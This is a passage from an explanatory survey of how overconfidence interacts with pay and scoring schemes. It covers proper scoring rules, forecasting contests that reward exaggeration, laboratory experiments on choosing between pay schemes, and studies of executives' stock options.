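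| Belief (true chance 0.6) | Expected reward in its own view | True average reward | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.60 | Brier reward |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Fixed fee |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.76 | Fixed fee |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.75 | Fixed fee |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.67 | Brier reward |

The pessimist who believes 0.2 also accepts, and does worse than the optimist. Both accept because of their certainty. Anyone with a belief above about 0.72 or below about 0.28 prefers the Brier reward to the fee, so the mildly optimistic agent at 0.7 declines. The offer therefore attracts overprecise agents, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic. It also attracts agents with good reason to be sure, such as one whose chance really is 0.9.

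An agent can make this mistake even if it isn't overconfident on average. The agent described earlier states 90% on five tasks and 30% on five others, and succeeds on three in each group. It expects an average Brier reward of 0.85, so it turns down the fee and gets 0.67. Its errors cancel out in its average stated probability but not in its expected reward, because the reward curve is convex and beliefs spread around the same average give a higher expected reward. The agent gets less than it expects because it sees a difference between the two groups when its success rate is 60% in both.

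The same pattern holds for every proper rule. A convex curve lies below any fixed fee over a single unbroken range of beliefs, if at all, so agents within that range decline and agents outside it accept. The range need not be centred on one half. If the employer adds a bonus of 1 for success to the Brier reward, *G* becomes 1 + *p*², which rises with *p* throughout. Against a fee of 1.50, only agents that believe their chance is above about 0.71 will accept. Honest reporting is still the best answer, since the bonus doesn't depend on the report, but the scheme now attracts agents that are optimistic about success rather than those that are certain of either outcome.

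An employer can stop this sorting by adding 0.05 to every Brier payment. The lowest expected Brier reward is 0.75, so the increase makes the scheme at least as good as the fee, whatever the agent believes. The extra payment is the same for every report, so an honest report still has the highest expected reward. The employer could also assign the scheme to everyone at no extra cost, but she would need the authority.

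An employer who pays agents by average score and lets them skip questions also rewards them for choosing easy ones. An accurate forecaster averages 0.75 on coin tosses and about 0.95 on events with a 95% chance. Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only when forecasters have faced exactly the same situations.

Paying forecasters relative to one another changes who wants to join. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), Kilgour and Gerchak proposed paying each forecaster the difference between her own score and the others' average. She can't affect the others' scores, so she still does best by reporting honestly. Without a subsidy, the payments add up to zero, so the organiser needs no budget.

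Suppose two people join the game, one believing the probability is 0.9 and the other 0.6. Under the Brier reward, each expects to win 0.09 from the other, the square of the difference between their forecasts. If 0.6 is correct, the first person will lose 0.09 on average. Disagreement is enough to make the game attractive if both trust their own judgement over the other's. Such trust is closer to overplacement than to overprecision. A more modest person would treat the other's forecast as evidence, revise her own belief and perhaps decline to play.

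### Why a prize for the top rank destroys honesty

Witkowski and colleagues observe that, outside laboratories, organisations usually rank forecasters and reward those at the top instead of paying each one according to their own score. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster" and a paid trip to a conference. One large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is easier to administer. But forecasters who want the prize try to maximise their chance of having the highest score rather than their average score.

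Suppose five forecasters all believe that an event has a 0.6 chance, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. If all report 0.6, they tie, and each has a 20% chance of the prize. If one reports 1.0 instead, she wins alone whenever the event happens, which gives her a 60% chance. Her average score, where higher is better, falls from 0.76 to 0.60, but the prize depends only on who ranks first.

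The other four won't stay honest either. The reports settle when three forecasters say 1.0 and two say 0. Each forecaster again has a 20% chance of winning, and nobody can gain by changing her report. Anyone who returned to 0.6 would never win, because somebody else is always exactly right. All five still hold the same moderate belief but claim certainty, so an observer who took their reports as their real beliefs would find them all badly overprecise.

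A forecaster who honestly reports an accurate probability can still lose a forecasting competition. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Alice correctly says that an event has a 50% chance, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Alice always loses, to Bob if the event happens and to Charlie if it doesn't.

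Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed a milder version in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), in which two forecasters receive a proper score and also value beating each other. The forecasters typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. Even a small bonus for winning has some effect, because if both believe an event has a probability of 0.6 and one reports 0.61 instead, she loses 0.0001 in average score but raises her chance of winning from 50% to 60%.

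Lichtendahl and Winkler note that such exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. A contest can therefore lead forecasters to exaggerate strategically without changing their beliefs or attracting people with mistaken ones. A decision maker who understands this incentive can correct for it and remain calibrated, but she needs to know how much each forecaster cares about winning.

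This happened in a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a site that hosts data science contests. Witkowski and colleagues recount that the winner, Andrew Landgraf, modelled both the games and what his competitors were likely to submit. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, so the organisers got a forecast designed to win.

### Whether more questions solve the problem

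Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, proved that asking many questions does not guarantee that honesty wins, despite the common argument that luck evens out in the long run. A weak forecaster can still gain by exaggerating, because more variable scores give her a better chance of a lucky win. A forecaster who is far ahead should instead move her reports towards her rivals', to reduce the chance that they overtake her.

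Suppose a forecaster is predicting tosses of biased coins. She knows which way each coin will probably land, and she is right 90% of the time. Her rival knows nothing and always says 50%, which earns him exactly 0.75 per toss. If she honestly says 90%, she beats him only when she is right on more than 70% of the tosses. If she says 70%, she needs to be right on only more than 60%. Over ten tosses, saying 70% instead of 90% raises her chance of winning from about 96% to 99%.

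Monroe and colleagues show that this incentive to hedge persists as the number of events grows, although she gains less by hedging. With 32 tosses, honesty would lose her the prize in only about one contest in 1,200, so a real forecaster might not bother to hedge. Hedging matters more to anyone who reads the reports, because the best forecaster will look underconfident and weak ones will look overconfident.

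They also found that two contestants report nearly honestly when each believes they can win and is uncertain enough about the other's reports and the outcomes. A long contest can undermine the first condition because the better forecaster builds a lead.

### Contests that restore honesty, and their cost

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results but infinitely many possible reports, so some changes in a report can't affect who wins. They therefore add a lottery. Each of the *n* forecasters starts with a 1/*n* chance of the prize. The organiser then adds 1/*n* times the difference between that forecaster's score and the average of the others' scores. This turns Kilgour and Gerchak's payment into a probability.

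In the example with five forecasters, honest reports of 0.6 again give each a 20% chance of winning. If one reports 1.0 instead, her chance rises to 23.2% when the event happens but falls to 7.2% when it doesn't. Her average chance is 16.8%, compared with 60% in the ordinary contest, so exaggerating now makes her less likely to win than reporting honestly.

However, luck largely decides the winner. With *n* forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore designed a second contest, which holds a separate lottery for each event and awards the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of the prize then approaches certainty as the number of events grows. Honest reporting is still the best strategy if the events are independent and forecasters treat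 them that way, so that news about one doesn't change their views on another. Election results in neighbouring states would violate this condition.

The second contest may need very many events. Suppose an organiser with 100 forecasters wants to be 95% sure of choosing one whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best, where accuracy is 1 minus the mean squared distance from the true probabilities. The original guarantee requires about 17.6 million events. Frongillo and colleagues' tighter analysis reduced this to about 440,000. An ordinary contest would need about 1,520 if everyone reported honestly, but it gives forecasters a reason not to. These numbers are enough even in the worst case, and an easier contest might need far fewer. But the 2017 basketball competition had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of only 2,278 yes-or-no events.

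Frongillo and colleagues offer a compromise that requires fewer events, based on a family of learning algorithms called Follow the Regularized Leader. In an ordinary contest, a tiny change in one report can decide who wins. Their method makes each forecaster's chance of winning respond gradually to her reports. This makes honesty only approximately the best strategy, but any report too far from a forecaster's belief is worse for her, whatever the others do. The number of events required grows with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, as in an ordinary contest with honest reports.

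A contest that rewards honest reporting can still attract people who are wrong. Suppose the single-event lottery has a $100 prize and costs $21 to enter, and four forecasters who correctly believe the event's probability is 0.6 have already joined. A fifth forecaster who agrees with them would expect to win $20, so she would stay out. If she believes the probability is 0.9, she expects to win $21.80, so she enters and honestly reports 0.9. Because the true probability is 0.6, she wins only $18.20 on average, which is less than the entry fee.

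## Laboratory experiments: who chooses which pay scheme

In theory, overconfident people choose convex pay even when a flatter scheme would earn them more. Larkin and Leider tested this in a laboratory at Harvard Business School, where they knew each person's options and could calculate what the scheme that person rejected would have paid.

### Linear or convex pay for multiplication

The 179 people in the main experiment multiplied two-digit numbers by one-digit numbers for nine rounds of 150 seconds. They earned a point for each correct answer and lost half a point for each wrong one. Everyone worked under the linear scheme for two rounds and the convex scheme for one. In each of the remaining six rounds, 138 people chose their own scheme and the other 41 were assigned one at random. The convex scheme paid more to participants who beat the higher of their scores from the first two rounds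 by at least 1.5 points.

Participants predicted their score before each round. They earned 50 cents for an exact prediction and 25 cents for one within a point. Larkin and Leider mainly measured overconfidence as the predicted score minus the actual score. By this measure, participants were slightly underconfident, by an average of 1.36 points, probably because they improved faster than they expected. Average scores rose from about 16 in the first round to 24 in the last. The experiment therefore compares more and less confident people in a group that did not overrate itself on average.

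The share of people choosing the convex scheme rose from 52% in the first round with a choice to 72% in the last. Most of this shift made sense, since people were improving and their targets stayed the same. In nearly 89% of rounds, people chose the scheme that would have paid them more if their prediction had been right, although some may have adjusted their prediction to match the choice they had just made. In each round, 20% to 30% of people chose the scheme that paid them less. About as many wrongly chose linear pay as wrongly chose convex pay.

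People at the 90th percentile of overconfidence were 23 percentage points more likely to choose the convex scheme than people at the 10th. Taste for risk made a similar difference (21 points). The highly overconfident were also 45 points more likely to wrongly choose the convex scheme, a mistake that cost them about 15% of their pay.

The 45-point figure is too high, because one bad round can make someone look overconfident and also make her choice of scheme look wrong. Suppose someone who usually scores 22 needs 21.5 for convex pay to be better. She predicts 22, chooses the convex scheme, has an unlucky round and scores 19. She then counts as overconfident by three points and her choice counts as a mistake, though she judged her ability correctly. Larkin and Leider therefore repeated the analysis using each person's score trend instead of the actual score. The difference fell to 26 points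 and the cost to 9% of pay. They also tried several other measures.

| Measure of overconfidence | Change in the chance of wrongly choosing convex pay |
|---|---|
| Prediction minus score in the same round | 3.6 percentage points higher per point of error |
| Prediction minus score expected from the person's trend | 3.0 higher per point of error |
| Average prediction minus score in the first three rounds | 0.7 higher per point of error |
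| Placing oneself in too high a quarter of the group | 22 higher |
| Agreeing with statements such as "I am a better driver than most people" | 3.9 higher per standard deviation |
| Extreme confidence in wrong trivia answers | 3.0 higher per answer, but not statistically significant |
| Predicted minus actual score on a trivia quiz | No detectable change |

The third measure is the cleanest because it was taken before anyone had a choice, and its effect is only a fifth as large as the first measure's. People hardly knew the task when they made these early predictions, so the predictions are a noisy measure of confidence, which would weaken the association. But initial overconfidence did go with poor choices overall. On a scale from the lowest pay their choices could have given them (0%) to the highest (100%), people who overrated themselves in the first three rounds reached 53%, and those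 who underrated themselves reached 73%. Drawing lots got people to 50%.

Feedback did little to help. After every round, people saw their score, their pay and whether their prediction was right. In further sessions with 76 people, Larkin and Leider also showed them, after the sixth round, what each scheme would have paid them for that round. Their mistakes did not become detectably rarer, even among those who had just seen that they had chosen the wrong scheme. In the last rounds of the main experiment, more than a quarter of people repeated their previous prediction exactly, even though their predictions were off by 15% on average.

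Larkin and Leider raised the top convex rate from $0.50 to $0.75 a point in the last three rounds for half of the participants who could choose their pay scheme. These participants did not become more overconfident, which is evidence against the idea that convex pay itself inflates beliefs, at least within one session.

### Who chose linear pay

People who chose the linear scheme scored about 8% less than people who were randomly assigned it. The scheme itself did not discourage people, since those randomly assigned it scored as well as those assigned the convex one. Much of the shortfall came from the 17% of choosers who took linear pay in all six rounds. On average they scored 2% below their best practice score, while the others beat theirs by 13%. Larkin and Leider conclude that linear pay attracted unmotivated people who worked below their ability, and that a firm might offer only convex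 pay to keep them away. These people were also somewhat more likely to be underconfident, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

Luck could also explain part of the shortfall. Larkin and Leider measured ability by the better of two practice scores. Someone with one lucky practice round would have looked more able than she was and faced a higher target. She would have been right to choose linear pay, but would have seemed to be slacking when her score returned to normal.

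When people in this experiment could choose their pay scheme, the convex scheme cost an average of 38 cents a point, compared with 30 cents for linear pay, because most people could beat their targets once they had practised. Larkin and Leider point out that real firms usually adjust sales targets at least once a year. A firm that wants to profit from overconfidence has to keep the target slightly above what its workers can achieve.

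### A thesis on whether people learn

In *Incentive Systems*, a master's thesis, Lukacs (2015) obtained Larkin and Leider's data and argued that they had overlooked learning. They had emphasised the share of people who were overconfident, which stayed near 38%. Lukacs measured the size of the errors as a percentage of the score. Among overconfident people offered the steeper scheme, the average error fell from 35% in the first round to 16% in the fourth and 9% in the ninth. The chance of choosing the better-paying scheme rose by about three percentage points a round. Those who became more accurate did not switch to linear pay, probably because by then they scored well enough to justify the convex scheme. Lukacs concludes that firms can underpay overconfident workers only in the short run.

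Larkin and Leider's figures partly support him. The share of people who overestimated their score by at least 20% fell from 15% in the fourth round to 8% in the ninth. But his method exaggerates the learning. An error of four points is 25% of a score of 16 but only 17% of a score of 24, so the same error becomes a smaller percentage as people improve. He also classified people as overconfident partly from their early errors, some of which were bad luck that would not recur. He found a steep improvement in "choices" even among overconfident people whose schemes were drawn by lot. They made no choice, so this can't have been learning, and some of the improvement among people who did choose may also be chance. The two analyses suggest that large errors shrink with practice but that many people still choose the wrong scheme after six attempts.

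### Changing confidence at random

Overconfident people may differ from others in ways that Larkin and Leider did not measure, and those differences could explain why they choose convex pay. Barron and Gravert (2019), in *Confidence and Career Choices*, addressed this by changing people's confidence experimentally. They gave 100 people in Berlin a short test of abstract reasoning, in groups of ten. Half the groups, chosen at random, got four easy puzzles in place of the four hard ones that the others got. Each person then estimated the probability that she was in the top half of her group, and could earn up to €2 for this estimate under a proper scoring rule.

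As Moore and Healy would predict, people who took the easy test thought they had done better than others who took it. On average, they put their chance of being in the top half at 84%, compared with 63% after the hard test. The correct average is 50% for both tests, so even the hard-test groups overplaced themselves.

Everyone then spent ten two-minute rounds moving sliders on a screen. The rank-dependent scheme paid €1 for every 20 sliders to people who had been in the top half on the test and nothing to the rest. The fixed rate was the same for everyone and rose from €0.15 to €0.80 over the rounds. Someone who doesn't mind risk should never take the fixed rate if they are 84% sure of being in the top half, but should switch to it when it reaches €0.65 if they are 63% sure. Everyone had to take the rank-dependent scheme in the first round. After that, people who had taken the easy test chose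 it 68% of the time and the others 50% of the time. The tests were assigned at random, so the difference in confidence very probably caused the difference in choices, unless the easy test also changed something else, such as people's mood.

The extra confidence lowered earnings only for people in the bottom half, who were wrong to be confident. Those who had taken the easy test earned €2.11 over the ten rounds, about 40% less than the €3.47 earned by those who had taken the hard one. People in the top half earned about €11 either way, since most of them were already confident and the easy test raised their confidence less.

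Confidence had no detectable effect on effort. In the first round, even people who gave themselves no chance of finishing in the top half, and so expected to earn nothing, moved about as many sliders as those who were certain they would finish there. The experiment therefore can't test the theory that overconfident people work harder for the same bonus.

Barron and Gravert changed people's overplacement and found that mistaken confidence can cause people to choose pay that depends on ability. Participants learned their rank only at the end, so the experiment doesn't show how long they would keep choosing that pay after seeing their results. People also don't always act on the beliefs they state. Barron and Gravert cite an experiment by Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) in which players failed to make the best move for their stated beliefs almost half the time.

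### Piece rates, tournaments and shared revenue

Dohmen and Falk (2006), in *Performance Pay and Multi-dimensional Sorting*, offered 240 students in Bonn a fixed payment of 400 points for ten minutes of multiplication. A third of the students could instead choose a piece rate of 10 points per answer. Another third could enter a two-person tournament that paid the winner 1,300 points and the loser nothing. The rest could join a partner and split their combined piece-rate earnings equally.

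| Alternative to the fixed payment | Share who chose it | Answers in an earlier five-minute test: those who chose it | Those who chose fixed pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 60% | 26.7 | 14.2 |
| Tournament | 49% | 25.8 | 14.8 |
| Shared revenue | 59% | 24.5 | 14.6 |

Ability clearly mattered. The piece rate paid more than the fixed payment for anyone who could give more than 40 answers in ten minutes, or 20 in five, so the average person in each group chose the scheme that earned them more.

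To separate ability from self-assessment, Dohmen and Falk asked people after the five-minute test how many of the other 19 in the room had done better than they had, and paid them for accuracy. Participants did not yet know they would choose a pay scheme, so that choice could not have influenced their answers. Dohmen and Falk also measured attitudes to risk by offering a series of choices between a sure sum and a coin toss for 400 points. Among people of equal ability, those who disliked risk were more likely to take the fixed payment. People who overestimated their rank were more likely to enter the tournament. According to Larkin and Leider's summary, overestimation did not predict who chose the piece rate or shared revenue.

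That contrast is unsurprising, because a person's rank doesn't affect what she earns from a piece rate. Everyone had also just spent five minutes working for the same piece rate and seeing how many answers they got right, so they had good information about themselves but little about their rivals. Someone considering a piece rate in an unfamiliar job might still overestimate her output.

Despite overconfidence, tournament entrants as a group earned well above the fixed payment, because each pair shared 1,300 points, or about 650 each on average. Only people with less than a 31% chance of winning should have taken the fixed payment. Some overconfident people probably earned less by entering than they would have from the fixed payment, but able people who doubted themselves gave up earnings by not entering.

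### Too many entrants

In Camerer and Lovallo (1999), participants decided whether to enter a market in which pay depended on rank in a trivia contest and fell as more people entered. Entrants could lose money as a group. According to Larkin and Leider's summary, participants who were overconfident about trivia were the most likely to enter, and they earned less as a result.

For some sessions, Camerer and Lovallo told recruits in advance that their results would depend on their knowledge of sports or current events. People who knew a lot about these subjects were more likely to volunteer. Even more participants entered the market in these sessions, and entrants lost money in most rounds, according to *Overconfidence*, a set of online notes on behavioural economics. Camerer and Lovallo called the mistake "reference group neglect". A student who knows more about sport than 90% of her university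 may be only average among people who volunteer for a sports quiz. She can judge her own knowledge correctly but still enter when she shouldn't, because she forgets that the quiz has attracted others like her.

The same reasoning applies to new businesses. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Kryptonite of Smart Decisions?*, Cain, Moore and Haran (2015) concluded that success in opening a burger restaurant depends on making better burgers than the competition, not just on being able to make them. To avoid this kind of mistake, an applicant would therefore need to know who else had applied as well as how skilled she was.

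Camerer and Lovallo's evidence on what caused the extra entry is weaker than Barron and Gravert's, because people who volunteer for a contest of skill may enjoy competing as well as think highly of themselves. Participants also received no feedback on their trivia performance, so they had little chance to correct their beliefs. The original study focused on men, and Barron and Gravert report that a replication by Dankova and Servatka (2018), which also included women, found the results highly sensitive to gender.

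### Employers who can see the mistake

In all these experiments, the experimenter set the pay. Sautmann instead let participants act as employers, to see whether they would take advantage of workers who misjudged themselves. Everyone first took a ten-question trivia quiz and guessed their score. The quarter who most overrated themselves and the quarter who most underrated themselves became workers, 46 in total, and were kept in separate groups. The other 46 participants became employers.

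A worker's quiz score determined his chance of success at the job, but he knew only his own guess. The employer saw the scores and guesses of everyone in the group, but did not know which worker she faced. She offered one wage for success and another for failure. The worker could refuse and take a fixed sum, or accept and decide whether to spend 20 points on effort, which raised his chance of success by 30 percentage points. In a control condition, the computer assigned each worker's ability at random and showed both sides the numbers for the group, so they had the same information.

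Pay varied with workers' confidence as the theory predicts. After allowing for differences between the groups in the control condition, Sautmann found that overconfident workers received expected wages about 21 points lower than underconfident ones, or 16% of the average. Employers made about 24 points more profit from overconfident workers, a gain of 36%. But much of this profit gap came from underconfident workers, who demanded more than their work was worth. By the same estimates, moving from the control condition to the real quiz scores raised employers' profits by about 7.5 points on overconfident workers and lowered them by about 16 on underconfident ones. These separate figures are less reliable than the gap between them, because they include the effects of anything else that differed between the conditions.

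However, most employers hardly adjusted the gap between the wages for success and failure to workers' confidence. Given how workers behaved, the most profitable offer to the overconfident group was 90 points for success and nothing for failure. For the underconfident group, it was 18 for success and 50 for failure, which doesn't motivate effort but costs the employer little because these workers expect to fail. Only the few most successful employers adjusted the gap in the right direction, and even for them the evidence is weak.

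Sautmann suggests that employers may have thought it unfair to pay less for success than for failure, or feared that workers would refuse such an offer. Only 2.7% of offers were of this kind, and workers did not refuse them more often. Employers may also have worried that an unusual contract would reveal what they knew. A worker offered 18 for success and 50 for failure might reasonably infer that he is better than he thought.

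The employers' advantage also faded. The figures above cover only the first eight rounds of each condition, when employers' extra profit from overconfident workers was 24 points. Over all the rounds it was about 9 points, too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment. Workers saw three outcomes in every round, and over time the overconfident held out for better wages while the underconfident accepted worse ones. This pattern fits Lukacs's reading better than Larkin and Leider's, possibly because Sautmann selected the people with the largest initial errors, who had the most to learn.

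### Advisers who compete for clients

Clients choosing an adviser, like people rating an AI model's answers, often have to judge before they know who is right, so confidence can affect their choice. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) reports experiments in which participants tried to sell advice to other participants. Sometimes several advisers competed for buyers, and sometimes each adviser had one potential customer. Advisers were overconfident in both settings, and more so when they competed, and their overconfidence helped them sell.

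*Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a press report on Moore's work reposted by the investment blog Crossing Wall Street, describes how this happened. Buyers had to guess weights, and before paying for advice they could see how confident each adviser was but not the adviser's answer. The more confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when buyers could only take or leave a single adviser's advice, so it was probably a response to rivals rather than an effect of practice.

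Selection and incentives both favour overconfidence here, because buyers choose the advisers who sound surest, and advisers who notice this have a reason to overstate their certainty. The advisers may also have come to believe what they were saying.

In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers whose errors they had seen, but according to the same press report, their preference for confidence outweighed this. The evidence is thin, but there is a reason to expect the result even from sensible buyers. Suppose one adviser correctly says that she is right 60% of the time, and a rival claims 90%. The buyer sees a 50% chance that the rival's claim is true and a 50% chance that he, too, is right only 60% of the time. If his first answer is wrong, Bayes's rule lowers the chance that his claim is true to 20%. The buyer should still expect him to be right 66% of the time, so the buyer should stay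 with him.

The overconfident adviser loses this buyer only if people who make false claims are also worse at the job. Suppose he would be right only half the time if his claim were false. One error then lowers his expected accuracy from 70% to about 57%, and the buyer should switch to the modest adviser. Publishing advisers' errors may therefore expose incompetence more than it discourages exaggeration by advisers who are as good as their rivals.

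### From an hour's work to a career

The main strength of these experiments is that researchers know what alternatives each participant had. When someone takes a sales job, nobody records which offers she rejected or what she would have earned from them. Firms also rarely let employees choose between pay schemes for the same job, so people usually have to change employers to change schemes, and employers differ in many other ways. Larkin and Leider cite a survey in which people with business degrees ranked lifestyle above pay when choosing a job. An effect that is clear in an experiment where two schemes differ only in pay could be much weaker when people choose between jobs.

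The stakes were also small. In Larkin and Leider's basic choice condition, wrong choices cost people an average of $3.64 over six rounds. But they were paid for only two of the ten rounds of multiplication and trivia, so they actually lost about 73 cents each on average. A person choosing between job offers has much more reason to check her expectations, for instance by asking current employees what they earn. She may also have more reason to protect a flattering belief about her ability when her career depends on it.

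Feedback in the laboratory is unusually fast and clear, which is partly why Larkin and Leider chose a simple task. If people keep misjudging how well they multiply after seeing an exact score every few minutes, they could misjudge how well they sell for much longer, since a poor quarter may be due to the economy or a difficult client. Lukacs makes the opposite point, that real workers have far more than nine rounds to learn from, though with annual bonuses those rounds come only once a year.

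None of the participants could build a reputation, wait for options to vest or leave for another employer, so these experiments provide little evidence about retention. Most participants were also students, who had not yet been through the sorting that the experiments were designed to study. Salespeople have applied for the job, got it and stayed. They may be more overconfident than students because the pay scheme attracts overconfident people, or less so because they have seen how much they earn under it.

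## Field data: executives, their options, and workers who stay

Researchers can often find out what companies paid their executives and how long the executives stayed, but rarely what the executives expected. In most studies of executives, researchers therefore infer these expectations from what the executives do with their stock options. A study of truck drivers has better evidence, because researchers asked the drivers every week how far they expected to drive.

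### Inferring confidence from unexercised options

Malmendier and Tate (2005) introduced the standard method of measuring executives' overconfidence. A chief executive's income and reputation already depend on her company, so she should keep her savings elsewhere. Once her options vest, she can use them to buy shares at the fixed price, sell them and invest the profit outside the company. If the share price is far above the fixed price, she has a lot to lose by waiting. Malmendier and Tate took repeated waiting as a sign that she is too optimistic about the company.

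Researchers use two main versions of the measure. Under the stricter one, Longholder, a chief executive counts as overconfident if she keeps an option until its final year even though the share price was at least 40% above the fixed price when that year began. The other, Holder67, requires less detailed records. She counts as overconfident on this version if the average gain available on her vested options is at least 67% of their average fixed price in two or more years, and the label applies from the first of those years onwards. For example, if her options let her buy shares at $30 and the shares trade at $51, the gain is $21, or 70% of the fixed price.

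Both versions measure optimism about a company's share price, which is only indirectly a self-assessment. Executives may also wait for other reasons. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) lists several: waiting postpones tax, some executives don't mind the risk or have hedged it, some know good news that investors don't, and some boards forbid them to sell. Malmendier and Tate later found that executives who waited earned poor returns by doing so, which counts against the idea that they had private information.

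If waiting reflects a lasting trait, an executive should behave similarly at her next company. Bayat, Salehnejad and Kawalek tested this in *Does CEO's Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence?*, using American executives who worked at two companies between 1996 and 2014. Holder67 classified 57% of 35 chief executives as overconfident at one company but not at the other. The same was true of 258 of 635 executives more generally, or 41%. Chance alone could produce figures like these. If 29% of executives had the label at each company, independently of whether they had it at the other, about 41% would have it at only one.

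The changes also correlated with the companies' financial condition. Executives tended to hold their options when their company had strong growth prospects, strong cash flow and low debt, and to exercise them under the opposite conditions. Bayat and his co-authors conclude that Holder67 doesn't measure overconfidence.

Their evidence shows that the label is a poor guide to personality, but it doesn't show that the people given it are realistic. Nobody can hold an option that is 67% in profit unless the share price has risen that far. An executive who is equally optimistic at two companies will get the label only at the one whose shares do well. She may also be too optimistic about one company and realistic about the next. More seriously, companies with rising share prices differ from others in many ways, including how they pay people.

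Kaplan and his co-authors offer some support for the stricter measure. They obtained assessments of more than 2,600 candidates for senior jobs from ghSMART, a consulting firm that interviews each candidate for about four hours. Of these, 67 later ran public companies, and nine of those were Longholders. The nine had scored lower than the other chief executives on general ability and on several traits, including analytical skill, organisation, listening and openness to criticism. Psychologists have linked many of these weaknesses to overconfidence. The other chief executives' options were about as far in profit, so a lack of opportunity doesn't explain why they were not Longholders.

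Nine people is a very small sample, and the interviewers did not rate overconfidence itself. A disorganised executive might also simply neglect her options. Support for Longholder doesn't necessarily extend to Holder67, which most of the pay research below uses. Longholders are much rarer; Bayat and his co-authors found only 12 among 1,060 executives who had worked at two companies. They also cite Hill, Kern and White (2014), who compared seven measures of executive overconfidence and found that they do not all capture the same thing.

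### More options for overconfident executives

The study of executive pay by Lisic and her co-authors, cited earlier for its three tests of the exploitation hypothesis, relies mainly on Holder67. An early draft, *Overconfidence and Incentive Compensation* (Humphery-Jenner, Lisic and colleagues, 2014), analysed 12,772 years of chief executives' pay at American companies between 1992 and 2011. Options made up 39% of pay on average. The share was 3.7 percentage points higher for overconfident chief executives than for others at similar companies, an increase of nearly a tenth.

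The difference was larger at companies with riskier shares or more influential patents. It also grew steadily with apparent overconfidence, which counts against the weak-incentive hypothesis. That hypothesis predicts that mildly overconfident executives get fewer options than realists. Overconfident executives below the chief executive also received more of their pay in options, whether or not the chief executive was overconfident. This suggests that companies were responding to individuals as well as following a general policy.

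Optimistic people may choose companies that offer many options, which could produce the same pattern. In the draft's data, overconfident chief executives tended to work at younger companies with higher valuations. The difference in pay remained when Humphery-Jenner and his co-authors compared different years at the same company, which makes this explanation less likely. But some of those comparisons are between years before and after a sharp rise in the share price, because executives are labelled overconfident after such a rise. A rising price may change how a board pays people for reasons unrelated to confidence.

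### Why the authors changed their explanation

In their 2014 draft, Lisic and her co-authors concluded that firms were using options to motivate overconfident executives. In the version published in 2016, they concluded from the same three kinds of evidence that firms were exploiting those executives.

| Evidence | 2014 draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining power | Overconfident chief executives with weaker bargaining power got a larger share of pay in options, which favours motivation | Those with stronger bargaining power got a larger share in options, which favours exploitation |
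| Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which increased board oversight | The option share fell less for the overconfident, which fits both explanations | The same result, now favouring exploitation |
| Accounting rule that made options look more expensive | The option share fell more for the overconfident, and so did their companies' market value, which favours motivation | The option share fell by a similar percentage for everyone, but cash and stock pay rose more for the overconfident, which favours exploitation |

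The draft measured executives' bargaining power by counting how many worked in the same industry, or in the same industry and state, and assumed that more executives meant more rivals for each job. But an industry with more executives usually has more companies that might hire them, which would strengthen their position. Under that reading, the same data would support the opposite conclusion. It is unclear from Lisic's summary of the published paper whether this explains the change.

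The Sarbanes-Oxley result is the same in the draft and the published version, but the explanation is different. In the draft, firms kept overconfident executives' options because the options motivated them well. The published explanation is that monitoring can replace options meant to motivate. Both are plausible, and the smaller cut in options isn't enough to show which is right.

The accounting rule, FAS 123R, took effect around 2005. Companies could usually record the cost of an option as zero before then, but the rule made them report an estimate of its value. The two findings about the option share may be compatible. For example, if an overconfident executive's share fell from 50% to 40% and a realist's fell from 40% to 32%, both shares fell by a fifth, but the overconfident executive's fell by two more percentage points.

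The main difference is that the draft also tested company value, which Lisic's summary doesn't mention. If options only exploit an executive's optimism, a small cut in them shouldn't change her decisions, so it should hardly affect the company's value. The draft found that after the rule, market value relative to assets fell more at companies with overconfident chief executives, mainly those that had relied heavily on options in 2003. This is the best evidence for motivation, although companies that use many options are often growing fast, and investors may have lowered their valuations for other reasons.

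Overconfident executives therefore probably got more of their pay in options, but it is much less certain that firms were deliberately saving money on them. A more direct test would compare the total cost of employing overconfident and realistic executives of equal ability. Using companies' earnings forecasts to measure optimism, Otto (2014) found that optimistic chief executives received less total pay, as the exploitation hypothesis predicts, but also smaller option grants, as the weak-incentive hypothesis predicts.

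### Fewer options in later years

Athanasakou, Ferreira and Goh (2022), in *Changes in CEO stock option grants*, also found that overconfident chief executives later received fewer options. They studied large American companies from 1992 to 2020 and used unexercised options to identify overconfidence. Unlike Lisic and her co-authors, they measured the options granted each year as a percentage of the company's shares and tracked how that percentage changed.

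An executive can be granted fewer options while they remain the same share of her pay. Suppose a board grants a chief executive 100,000 options each year at the current share price of $50. If the price doubles to $100, each new option is worth roughly twice as much, so a board that wants to keep the grant's value and its share of her pay constant will halve the number. Her old options are now 100% in profit, so she will count as overconfident if she keeps them. The board may have halved the number without considering her confidence at all.

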